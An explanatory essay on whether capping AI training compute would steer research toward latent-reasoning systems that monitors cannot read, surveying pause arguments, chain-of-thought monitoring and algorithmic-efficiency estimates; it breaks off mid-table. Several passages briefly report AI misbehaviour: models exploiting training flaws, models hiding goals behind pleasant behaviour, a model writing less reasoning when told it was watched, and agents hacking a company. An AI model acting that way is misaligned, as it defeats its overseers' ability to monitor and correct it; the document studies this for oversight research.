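# Whether capping AI training compute would push research toward less readable AI systems

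## Compute caps, readable reasoning and how one might endanger the other

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute cap is a binding limit on that number or on the hardware anyone may use for training. Many people who want an AI pause, a deliberate halt or slowdown in the development of the most capable ("frontier") systems, propose imposing it through a compute cap.

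Some critics reply that a cap would redirect research instead of stopping it. Researchers would look for ways to do more with less compute, and the resulting systems might reason in a form nobody can read. Today's leading language models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary words, so these critics think a cap could make AI harder to oversee. No government has yet imposed a binding cap, so the evidence on either side is indirect.

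### Why regulators and pause advocates aim at compute

According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take roughly a thousand such chips a year. The paper estimates that, on optimistic assumptions about price, renting the hardware would cost about $7 million for a run of that size and about $70 million for one of 10²⁶ FLOP.

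Lawmakers already use compute thresholds to trigger legal duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither rule forbids training above its threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says these thresholds are appealing because they offer an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

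Limits on compute are also easier to enforce than limits on data, algorithms or trained models, which anyone who holds a copy can share. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in big, power-hungry buildings, which outsiders can detect. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, inspectors can count them, and a handful of companies control key steps in making them. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, argues in an essay on restraining AI development that the US might become confident that China is not building new data centres, but would struggle to rule out a secret effort to improve algorithms. These differences have led to proposals such as the "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and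 colleagues, 2025), whose authors include a member of the campaign group PauseAI.

However, a cap relies more heavily on the compute figure than a trigger does. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of loose correlations, from training compute to a model's prediction error, from prediction error to capabilities, and from capabilities to risk. They recommend using compute thresholds as a first filter, followed by closer tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute figures, as a cap would. The worry that compute may not track danger is therefore familiar among people who favour regulating compute.

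### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement that lets a developer reach the same performance with less training compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use a simple yardstick: one algorithm is twice as good as another if it achieves the same result on a benchmark with half the compute. This gives a way to combine hardware and ideas in one quantity:

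effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a law caps training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP but doesn't limit algorithmic efficiency, which we count as 1 on the day the law takes effect. Some years later, researchers have twice halved the compute needed for a given result, so efficiency is 4. A developer who trains at the cap now gets a model that would have taken 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. Matching the performance the cap originally allowed takes only 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the legal limit.

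Ho and colleagues derive the quantity from a scaling law, an equation fitted to past training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network), D the amount of training data, and the remaining letters are constants. They then represent efficiency gains as growth in N and D, so that a model built in year Y behaves as if it had N·e^(a(Y−Y₀)) parameters and D·e^(b(Y−Y₀)) data, where Y₀ is a reference year and a and b are rates of improvement. Physical compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute is roughly 6ND·e^((a+b)(Y−Y₀)). The exponential is the efficiency factor, which they estimate has doubled about every eight months.

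Multiplying the two factors treats them as independent, and they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of innovations might improve efficiency by only a factor of 20, compared with a standard estimate of 22,000. Some methods help only in large runs, so a cap could slow the second factor as well. But any cap near the size of recent frontier runs would be many orders of magnitude above 10¹⁶ FLOP, and most of the gains already found would remain available. It might still block methods that need larger runs than the cap allows.

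A cap's effect also depends on which operations it counts. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then improve it with further training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such later improvements can match the gain from using 5 to 20 times more training compute. They still recommend counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning, the usual form of later training when they wrote, typically used around 1% as much compute. The AI Act's recitals favour counting everything. A cap that counted only pretraining would leave later training unlimited, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outcomes instead of training it to imitate examples. Critics of a pause name reinforcement learning as one area that research might move into.

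### How a language model reasons in words

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Most frontier developers now pretrain a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, and then use reinforcement learning to make it reason at length in this way. This is the present paradigm, meaning a shared way of building AI systems.

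The reasoning should show up in the text because of how a transformer passes information between its layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information moves upward through a fixed stack of layers as the network computes each token. It can return to the lower layers only through the token the model writes, which becomes part of the next input. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. Similarly, someone who can do short sums in their head may need paper for long division, and anyone with the paper can then see the working. Because the model learned from human writing, it tends to use words in their usual senses.

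This helps oversight because a second program, a monitor, can read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious, so that the developer can block the action or look more closely. Models that exploit flaws in their training tasks have often written beforehand that they would, in phrases like "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues separate cases where a model needs to write its reasoning down from cases where it only tends to. Monitoring is more reliable when the model needs to, and they expect this to be true of many of the gravest dangers, such as planned sabotage. They leave open whether the most serious harms require long reasoning. They also grant that a chain of thought can look harmless while the incriminating reasoning remains in the network's internal activations.

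In latent reasoning, which some researchers call "neuralese", the intermediate steps stay in internal vectors of numbers. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that feeds the network's last hidden state back in as its next input without turning it into a word. An agent that learns from reward alone, with no human text, has no language to reason in, so an observer can study only its actions and internal numbers.

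### Readable, interpretable, alignable

An AI system is readable (or legible) if people or monitoring software can follow its reasoning, either by reading its text or by analyzing its internals. People debating a pause often conflate readable text with two other properties, interpretable internals and being easy to align.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) splits readability into legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the answer). Researchers also distinguish faithfulness (how far a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer) from monitorability (how well an observer can use it to predict the model's behaviour). For example, a chain of thought that misdescribes how the model reached its answer is unfaithful, but it could still be quite useful to a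 monitor if it includes a plan to cheat.

Interpretability is the study of what a network's internal activations and weights represent and do. Korbak and colleagues call progress in the field promising but think reliable tools for overseeing language-model agents need further breakthroughs. Today's language models thus write fairly readable text, but researchers still don't understand most of what happens inside them. Conversely, researchers might fully work out the internals of a small network that produces no text.

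Alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that alignment research has made great progress, citing training on human feedback, which turned unruly language models into helpful assistants. Her claim is about behaviour, and it could hold for a model whose reasoning nobody could read. A model can also be readable but badly aligned, for example if it states in plain English that it will sabotage a task. According to Korbak and colleagues, training the reasoning steps directly might improve a model's behaviour but make its chain of thought a poorer guide to what it is doing, and a developer could reasonably accept that trade-off.

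### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the case against a compute cap runs as follows.

1. A cap leaves algorithmic research free.
2. Research effort moves toward methods that save compute.
3. Those methods yield less readable systems.
4. The present paradigm is comparatively alignable and would stay readable without a cap.
5. The loss outweighs what the added time buys.

The conclusion depends on all five claims. Someone could accept that a cap would push researchers toward efficiency but deny that efficiency makes AI harder to read.

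Whether algorithmic research stays free (step 1) depends on what a given pause proposal restricts and on how far algorithms can advance without large runs. *We're not ready*, which supports a moratorium, imagines a US ban on training runs above a compute threshold, with no measures against gains in algorithmic efficiency, and judges it probably good anyway. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the pause debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that halting big runs might slow algorithmic progress only very slightly. A cap on hardware would slow it more than a cap on single runs because, as Carlsmith notes, algorithmic research currently relies on a lot of compute for experiments.

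Step 2 is a prediction about how developers would behave, and the best test is what they have done when real restrictions kept them from getting chips. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expects slower growth in compute to turn researchers toward more efficient hardware and algorithms, and toward methods built for specific applications. The sceptical reply in *Cruxes for overhang* is that companies already have every reason to pursue algorithmic improvements, whether or not they can scale up. If so, a cap would redirect less effort than the critics suppose.

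The link from efficiency to unreadability (step 3) looks, on its face, like the weakest of the five. Ho and colleagues list faster ways of computing attention (the operation by which a transformer relates tokens to one another), better training data and improved optimisation among the sources of past progress, and nothing in that list requires a model to stop reasoning in words. CSET's application-specific systems may be hard to read, but they are also narrower. Supporters of limits can even hope that a cap would lead to more readable AI. Keep The Future Human describes systems that combine AI with ordinary software and whose workings people could monitor.

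A compute cap could still push developers toward less readable reasoning. Every word of reasoning takes computation, and a model writes a great many of them during reinforcement learning. Keeping those words for oversight therefore imposes a safety tax, the extra compute or lost performance that a developer accepts in order to use a safer method, and a cap could make that tax harder to bear. Developers might penalise long chains of thought, which Korbak and colleagues warn can make a model skip important steps. Or they might turn to latent reasoning, which is attractive, according to the survey *The Latent Space* (2026), because reasoning in words is often redundant. However, *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) finds that such models are hard to train as well as hard to interpret, which weakens the case that scarce training compute would favour them. The most relevant evidence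 comes from experiments with latent reasoning and with networks not built on language.

Step 4 claims that language models are easier to align than the alternatives and forecasts that they will stay readable without a cap. The first claim draws on the same experiments. Testing the forecast requires measuring frontier models over time, and Korbak and colleagues give reasons to doubt it. More reinforcement learning could let chains of thought drift away from legible English, and a developer might adopt a latent-reasoning design even without a cap. If readability is going to fade anyway, a cap would not be responsible for all of the loss.

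No experiment can settle step 5, because it weighs a risk against a benefit and both are guesses. Carlsmith reckons that in an idealised pause that works as intended, each further year of delay is worth having if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, because the other dangers people face while they wait are about that size. The critics add the risk that a pause would push research toward less readable systems. Suppose, for illustration, that a three-year pause cut the risk by one point a year, but the move to less readable systems added four points. The pause would then leave the risk one point higher. A pause that also protected readable reasoning would add less risk.

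## The argument as its authors state it, and the replies

The best-known critics of an AI pause each defend only some of the argument's five steps. Several predict that a cap would push researchers toward more efficient algorithms, but hardly any add that the resulting systems would be harder to read. The most complete version of the argument is a forum comment a few paragraphs long, which offers no evidence.

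### White boxes and loopholes

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, written for an online debate in 2023, Nora Belrose makes three main objections to a pause. She argues that it would confine alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, the leading model of the time. It would also make a sudden jump in capabilities more likely, because hardware would keep improving while training was paused. Her third objection is that it would drive research underground or into countries with looser rules. None of the three is about a move toward less readable AI.

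Much of the essay defends Belrose's optimism about alignment, which rests on the idea that neural networks are "white boxes". She calls brains black boxes because nobody can observe most of what happens inside them, let alone edit it, so parents have to raise children through example, reward and punishment. Developers, by contrast, can read and overwrite every number in an artificial network. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation computes which way to nudge each weight to improve performance, and gradient descent applies these nudges repeatedly. Belrose infers that a secret plan to harm people would probably not survive this process, because gradient descent acts on the whole computation and favours the simplest solution that performs well, and plotting does nothing to earn better human feedback.

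However, Belrose calls a network a white box because the training algorithm has access to everything in it. A developer could print out every weight and still have no idea what the model was planning, so a white box in this sense can be unreadable to people. Her argument also applies to any network trained by gradient descent, including models that reason in latent vectors and most modern reinforcement-learning agents. If she is right, developers could align those systems too, and a cap that pushed research toward them would do less harm than the redirection argument requires.

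According to *Pause For Thought*, several other participants in the debate, including the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, doubted her premise. They suggested that training models to behave well might produce AI that says nice things to the people in charge while keeping different goals. In that case, developers could learn little from a model's good behaviour, and being able to read its reasoning would matter much more.

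Belrose comes closest to the redirection argument in one item on her list of ten likely consequences. She predicts that legal labs would exploit loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model, for example by building models that have fewer parameters than GPT-4 but use them more efficiently. She says this would distort research "in hard-to-predict ways".

That covers the first two steps of the argument: the rules leave some research free, and effort moves there. Step 3 adds the prediction that the distortion would favour less readable systems, and someone who calls the distortion hard to predict can't also predict that. Belrose thinks today's language models are going well, which is part of step 4, but she compares them with children and pets and never claims that they are easier to align than other kinds of AI. Her example also depends on a crude rule, a limit on parameters, which is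 easy to get round. A limit on FLOP would close that loophole and leave only real gains in efficiency legal.

A commenter called the essay's warning about sudden jumps a straw man, because nobody was proposing a temporary halt followed by the removal of all limits. This objection doesn't apply to the loophole prediction, which would apply for as long as any limit lasted.

### Partial pauses that leave algorithms free

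Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy when he wrote *We're not ready*, would pause AI immediately if the decision were his. His preferred pause covers general improvements in AI capabilities, the production of chips for large training runs, and algorithmic innovations that could contribute significantly to those improvements. Step 1 is false for such a pause, because the pause would also restrict algorithmic research.

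He worries that campaigners who ask for this will get something weaker, such as a temporary ban on large training runs that doesn't restrict algorithms, hardware or later improvements to trained models. Developers might then find ways to scale up that the ban didn't technically cover, or the ban might lapse. Either could make progress much faster than if nobody had paused, and could intensify the international race. He also fears that a badly enforced rule would work as an honour system, in which the developers most worried about risk drop out and the least worried race ahead.

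Karnofsky gives qualified approval to one partial pause, a US ban on large training runs, partly because a law with broad public support would signal how serious the threat is. He thinks an executive order would be bad if it had spotty enforcement and was likely to fall at the next change of government. He holds both views with little confidence. He is concerned throughout with speed and with who does the research, and doesn't discuss whether the resulting AI systems would be readable.

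Some pause supporters reply that a pause has failed if it lets algorithms advance. One of them wrote in a forum discussion that a successful pause would make further algorithmic progress taboo. This avoids the objection by definition but leaves open how anyone would enforce a limit on ideas.

One forum commenter, who would rather nationalise frontier AI development than pause it, argues that a compute limit "explicitly pushes research" toward algorithms that get around it. Developers might split a large run into pieces that each fall below the limit, or look for methods that learn from far less data and computation. The commenter is confident that such methods exist and that researchers would find them quickly, but withholds the reasons for fear of helping them, so readers cannot check this central claim. The commenter's concern is that progress would spread to many small groups that governments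 would struggle to control.

Another commenter comes closer to the full argument by imagining an economy of 26 tasks, labelled A to Z from easy to hard. In this economy, language models can automate A to Q but will never manage R to Z, which require a new and more dangerous kind of AI. As language models spread, they take the easy profits, so newcomers have less reason to develop the dangerous kind. On this view, the commercial success of language models makes AI safer, and a policy aimed at big computing clusters might undo that by sending researchers to alternative approaches with "dangerous/unstudied core dynamics". The person they were answering agreed and added that scale is safe while new theoretical research is dangerous.

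The commenter compares language models with whatever might replace them, which Belrose does not do. An unstudied system may be hard to understand at first, but the commenter gives no reason to think it would stay opaque once researchers studied it. The argument also works only if language models stop short of being dangerous. Another participant objected that developers can fairly easily add self-directed learning and agency to a language model, and that every better language model therefore brings dangerous AI closer. The commenter concedes that commercial success might also weaken the argument by generating enough excitement to draw more people into basic research.

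### Cheap but uneconomical research

Defenders of step 2, the claim that effort would move toward efficiency, have to explain why companies aren't already making that effort. A commenter in one forum debate said the redirection argument seems to require big labs to be doing obviously inefficient research, which a clumsy government might improve by accident.

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, published in August 2026 after OpenAI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, offers an answer. Its author, who had favoured a pause, questioned antra, who works on alignment and is a main contributor at Anima Labs. According to antra, few people outside the leading labs research new architectures or training methods on a commercial scale, because investors correctly expect the leaders to get there first. The work doesn't need much compute or money, antra says, but it is "mostly just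 uneconomical to try". Antra argues that a threat of real regulation would change that and scatter the research across grey and black markets. Antra also doubts that any limit on training new systems would last more than three or four years before somebody defected.

In the comments, a participant who shares antra's view adds that many talented people now stay out of the field because they think frontier labs are impossible to catch, and that a cap would give them a chance. But the participant also says that work on new architectures would still need billions of dollars and many megawatts of power, which is hard to reconcile with antra's claim that it is cheap. Outsiders can't easily start a project of that size, and it would leave more for inspectors to find.

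A pause supporter in the thread asks why cutting off scaling would raise the return on efficiency research. Companies can pursue both, and presumably fund any efficiency project that pays for itself. The supporter also doubts that idle talent would rush into efficiency research, since people have plenty of opportunity to succeed by finding clever uses for existing AI.

Banning larger runs frees staff and money that would have gone into scaling, though the supporter is right that it doesn't make an efficiency project more productive. When every company faces the same cap, better algorithms also become one of the few ways left to beat a rival, so a given gain may be worth more to the company that finds it. The size of the shift depends on how many good ideas are still unfunded. We can't learn that by reasoning about incentives, and the record of algorithmic progress is a better guide.

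Another forum commenter, by contrast, would be "overjoyed" to see all AI research go underground. The commenter thinks the main danger comes from thousands of researchers who can freely share results, and that small cells that couldn't publish, raise money or sell services would advance much more slowly. Such cells would also be harder to oversee, though for reasons that have little to do with whether their systems reason in words. The whole Anima Labs exchange is about secrecy, incentives and political competence, and antra never says that the resulting AI would be less readable.

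### Agents built from readable steps

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argues that language-model systems are worth protecting. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he calls language-model agents "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems". He means programs in which language models carry out tasks that people can understand and pass on the results in a form people can follow. AutoGPT, an early example, pursued a goal through a series of steps, and a person who understood the goal would probably approve each one.

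A developer can reach a given level of ability by training a larger model or by building a better agent around a smaller one. Christiano prefers the second approach. He thinks that when developers train a model end to end, optimising the whole system for its results without specifying how it should reach them, a more complex model is more likely to conceal its goals. Using weaker models within a framework designed by people reduces that risk, makes the system's behaviour easier to follow and gives developers more places to intervene.

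This supports step 4 but counts against step 3. A cap on training compute forbids larger models but allows agent-building. If Christiano is right, some of the effort that a cap redirected would go into systems that are more readable than the ones it prevented. In the discussion under *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he says that "No big models" is much easier to enforce than a ban on reinforcement learning, and that it comes close to the real aim of minimising black-box, end-to-end training.

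His post is about whether to publish what models can do, and he doesn't endorse a cap in it. He describes himself as ambivalent about many forms of pause. One reason is that if hardly anyone invests in agents now, neglected improvements pile up, and a small investment later could produce a sudden gain. He guesses that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day. But he also considers whether existing models could already transform the world, given the right agent design. In that case, he writes, the priority would be to slow progress past GPT-4 and use relatively safe systems to do the work.

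Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought Christiano was describing a kind of agent that developers would soon abandon. He expected them to train models end to end on complicated tasks, which would produce agents that are hard to audit. He also predicted that chains of thought would become less faithful as models improved, and that models would start doing the same reasoning internally. Christiano offered to bet that writing out reasoning and using tools would give models a growing advantage over answering immediately. He guessed that end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference.

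Developers have since used a great deal of reinforcement learning to train their models, as Habryka expected, and it has taught the models to reason at length in words, as Christiano hoped. This happened without a compute cap, and a cap that counted reinforcement learning would restrain the training that Habryka feared.

A later participant called Habryka's prediction largely false for as long as transformers dominate, because transformers are bad at chaining several steps of reasoning without writing them down. But Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, a 2026 proposal for measuring how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without writing it down, warns that some changes of architecture could significantly reduce monitorability. So the danger in step 3 is real if a cap leads developers to replace the transformer, but much weaker if they respond by building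 better agents out of existing models.

### A new paradigm with or without a pause

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that language models will ever transform the world in the way many AI researchers expect. In 2023 he wrote that a pause on unprecedentedly large training runs would probably be good if language models are the route to AI that would, and probably counterproductive if the route is very different, as he thinks it is. He argues that with better algorithms, the amount of compute used for GPT-4 would be plenty, and much less might be enough. He estimates that a human brain performs fewer operations per second than a single good graphics chip. On this view, the research that matters happens in small experiments, which a cap on large runs would hardly affect.

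Byrnes says a pause in scaling might slow algorithmic progress because AI tools for coding and research would improve less, some advances may require runs at least as large as GPT-4's, and companies would have less profit to reinvest in research. But he says a pause might also speed progress up, because giant runs may distract researchers from finding better algorithms. Reaching the cutting edge would also cost less, so a wider range of companies would get there and compete more narrowly on algorithms. On balance he expects faster algorithmic progress, but he isn't very confident.

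One reader thought Byrnes had underrated the help that researchers get from AI. Byrnes answered that he put AI assistants in the same category as programming tools and online help sites. That judgement is out of date, as *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes AI as already helping to build the next generation of AI. A cap would leave researchers the assistants they have but deny them the better ones that larger runs might have produced, so this part of Byrnes's list now favours a pause more than it did.

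Byrnes agrees with the critics that limits on scaling would probably speed up research toward a more dangerous and less readable kind of AI. But he expects that kind of AI to arrive eventually whether or not governments restrict large training runs. If he is right, a cap would mainly make the loss of readability happen sooner. He suggests that researchers stop publishing ideas that could lead to such AI, though he admits this might delay it only a little.

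Scott Alexander tries to put a number on how soon a new paradigm might come in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted n years should last about n more. In its usual mathematical form, the chance of a replacement within the next r years is

r / (n + r)

Language models built on transformers are about nine years old, so the chance of an equally revolutionary successor within three years is 3/12, or 25%. This matches Alexander's estimate. He takes deep learning to be sixteen years old, which gives a 25% chance of a change as big within about five years. The same formula gives 10/19, or about 53%, for a successor to language models within ten years.

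These figures assume no pause, and they are only as reliable as the rule of thumb behind them. That rule counts calendar years and ignores how many people are looking for a successor, which a cap might change. A new paradigm might also be readable. Even so, the estimate counts against the assumption that language models would stay dominant indefinitely without a cap. The estimate matters most for long pauses. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (October 2026), researchers who propose a global halt to making chips that can train frontier models say the halt could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

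Developers may also give up readable reasoning without changing paradigm. TechTalks' *Why LLMs should stop thinking out loud (and what comes after chain-of-thought)* (2026) attributes much of companies' AI spending to written reasoning, at a time when Uber has reportedly used up a year's AI budget in months and Meta has capped its internal spending. The article doesn't mention a pause, but the pressure it describes supports part of the critics' argument, because scarce computing power can make wordy reasoning look wasteful. However, the shortage is mainly of computing power for running models, whereas a compute cap limits training. The halt proposed in Mint would still allow the production of chips for running approved models, which might make written reasoning cheaper.

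In another forum discussion, two participants disagreed about how soon latent reasoning might pay off, but both thought every AI company would adopt it if it made models meaningfully more capable. If they are right, companies will keep using readable reasoning only while the alternatives perform worse or something stops them from switching.

### Whether language models are worth keeping

Some people think the critics are trying to protect something with little value. In the thread under *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, one participant argues that every mind, natural or artificial, is a vast and inscrutable set of numbers, so attempts to align it will always be approximate and will sometimes fail. The participant compares a model's safeguards to the body's defences against cancer, which work for years and then fail. On this view, people will eventually lose control of language models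 as they would of any other system, so replacing them with a different kind would change little.

This participant supports a halt anyway, because delaying a catastrophe by ten years would give eight billion people ten more years of life each, or 80 billion years in all. This reason doesn't depend on alignment research, so the redirection argument counts against it only if a cap would bring the catastrophe forward.

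Others are much more hopeful. In *Against doom and pause AI*, segyges quotes a writer who now thinks that aligning present language-model agents is "fairly straightforward" and that ordinary research has a good chance of doing it within ten years. If so, abandoning language models would be a real loss. But ten years is a long time in AI, so the same forecast is also a reason to slow down, provided researchers can keep working with language models in the meantime.

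Doubts about alignment don't by themselves make readability worthless, because a monitor can still catch a badly aligned model that writes down its plans. To show that little is at stake, the pessimist must also argue that reading models' reasoning is failing as a safeguard. Rodriguez argues this from the pro-slowdown side, reporting that OpenAI's Astra model wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The more such findings show that readability is already poor, the less of it a cap could destroy, and the weaker step 4 becomes.

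### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how much these disagreements matter. The numbers are invented. Suppose that the first AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe carries a 20% risk of doing so if it is readable and a 40% risk if it isn't. Let p be the chance that it is readable. Then

overall risk = p × 20% + (1 − p) × 40%

Suppose p is 60% without a pause, so the overall risk is 12% + 16% = 28%. If a pause pushes research away from language models and p falls to 30%, the risk becomes 6% + 28% = 34%. But the pause also gives people more time to prepare. To bring the risk back to 28%, that preparation would have to lower it by 6 percentage points, a relative cut of about 18%.

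Suppose instead that developers would probably have abandoned readable reasoning anyway, so that p is only 40% without a pause. The overall risk is then 32%, and the added time has to cut it by 2 points out of 34, or about 6%. The other disputes can go through the same formula:

| What changes | Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause, before counting the added time | Relative cut needed to break even |
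|---|---|---|---|
| The pause lowers the chance of a readable system from 60% to 30% | 28% | 34% | about 18% |
| The chance without a pause is only 40% | 32% | 34% | about 6% |
| Readable systems are nearly as dangerous (35% risk) | 37% | 38.5% | about 4% |
| The pause favours readable agents and raises the chance from 60% to 70% | 28% | 26% | none |

The third row represents people who think language models offer little safety, and the last follows Christiano's reasoning about agents. Byrnes's objection affects the added time instead. If a cap speeds up algorithmic progress enough for dangerous AI to arrive sooner, the pause adds no time and fails in every row but the last.

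Researchers also disagree about how much good the extra time would do. Belrose expects very little. She argues that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI to study, and their theorising taught them little and misled many. She thinks a pause would bring back those conditions. But researchers under a cap would still have the existing models to study. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander reports that the handful of alignment researchers he had asked in 2023 still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4.

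The calculation assumes that extra time makes both kinds of system safer in the same proportion, which favors the pause. Researchers would probably spend much of the time studying language models, and their methods might not work on an unreadable successor. One participant in the Anima Labs thread thinks the whole question of a pause depends on whether alignment methods transfer from one model to the next. If none of the work transferred, the extra time could reduce only the 6 points of risk that come from readable systems after the pause. To break even, researchers would have to remove all 6 points in the first case, making readable systems perfectly safe, and 2 points, or a third, in the second.

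## Data on how far AI research can advance with less compute

How long a compute cap delays AI progress depends on how fast algorithms improve while it lasts, and its effect on readability depends on which algorithms researchers choose to improve. Economic research on how inventors respond when other inputs become scarce supports the claim that a cap would shift effort toward saving compute. AI researchers have measured how quickly training has become more efficient, but their measurements differ by more than a factor of ten on how fast the savings might arrive.

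### What economists expect when an input becomes scarce

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks proposed that when an input becomes more expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. For example, if wages rise faster than the price of machines, firms have more to gain from labour-saving machinery.

Daron Acemoglu developed the idea into a theory of directed technical change, in which inventors face two opposing incentives. Scarcity raises an input's price, so inventions that get more out of each unit become more valuable. But inventions that use a plentiful input have a larger market. Inventors mostly try to get more out of the scarce input if the plentiful one can't easily replace it, and work on technologies that use the plentiful input if it can.

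In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), David Popp studied US patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that inventors patented more energy-efficient technology when energy prices rose. In the long run, a 10% rise in price led to about 3.5% more patenting in the fields he studied. The stock of useful earlier knowledge also had a strong effect, because inventors found more savings when they had earlier research to build on.

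Unlike a price rise, a compute cap prevents a developer who reaches it from buying more training compute at any price, so better algorithms become worth as much to that developer as the extra compute would have been. A developer far below the cap isn't under this pressure, and might even pay less for chips if the biggest buyers need fewer. A cap on the size of single runs would therefore mainly redirect research at the largest labs, whereas a cap on hardware would make compute scarcer for everyone.

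This supports step 2 of the redirection argument but doesn't show whether the savings would come from unreadable methods. A cap could encourage researchers to improve the training data for language models or to look for something to replace them.

### How fast training has become more efficient

The standard historical estimate is that required compute halves every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which means it falls by a factor of nearly three each year. Ho and colleagues found this by fitting their scaling law to language models released between 2012 and 2023. Their data included 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the gains that developers have since made by teaching models to reason.

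Two analyses from December 2025 suggest faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out to solve a measurement problem: models master most benchmarks within months or years, so no single test can track progress for long. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale by fitting this equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

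C is a model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α controls how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

To separate better algorithms from bigger training runs, they assume that capability also follows

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is the capability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The rise in b over time is algorithmic progress, and dividing it by k converts it into a saving in compute. Their main estimate is that required compute falls sixfold each year, with a range from 2 to 50. The range is wide largely because they had to estimate k from just 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families.

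*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, uses a simpler method. For each of a series of capability levels, it tracks over time the smallest amount of compute that any model had used to reach that level. For models released between 2023 and 2025, this amount fell about 60-fold a year on a weighted average across levels, and the median was 16-fold. The paper's overall estimate for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

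The individual levels gave rates from about 2 to about 30,000, and a reader argued that results this erratic made the method unreliable. The reader blamed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, making later models look very efficient by comparison. The author reran the analysis without those two models and got an average of 44 and the same median. The reader withdrew that explanation but still thought the estimate was too high, partly because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks. Both agreed that a factor of three was too low for this kind of progress.

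"This kind of progress" is catch-up, in which later developers match a result that someone has already achieved. They know the result is possible, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can often use the leader's model to train their own, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from, using about 3% of that model's training compute. Developers at the frontier have no better model to learn from. A cap would leave today's models available for distillation but prevent anyone from training a much larger one, so the catch-up figures are a better guide to how soon small developers could match current systems than to how soon anyone could surpass them.

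*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from the research institute Epoch AI, collects the main estimates, whose error bars range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author, who worked on the 2024 estimate, now guesses 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The review also reports a serious objection to the 2024 model, which assumes that every lab has equally good algorithms at any given time. This is clearly false, and correcting for it might make the rate as much as nine times slower.

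### How long a small developer would take to catch up

Carlsmith uses the eight-month halving time to estimate how long a pause could hold. If a leading developer stops and a rogue developer with only 10% of its compute carries on, the rogue needs algorithms ten times as efficient to match the leader. A tenfold gain takes about 3.32 halvings, or about 27 months. A developer with 1% of the compute needs twice as many halvings, or about 53 months.

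More generally, if required compute falls by a factor g each year and the rogue has a share s of the leader's compute, the wait in years is

log(1/s) / log(g)

The same sum with the other estimates gives very different answers.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in required compute | Months to catch up with 10% of the compute | Months with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), slow end of interval | 1.8× | 47 | 93 |
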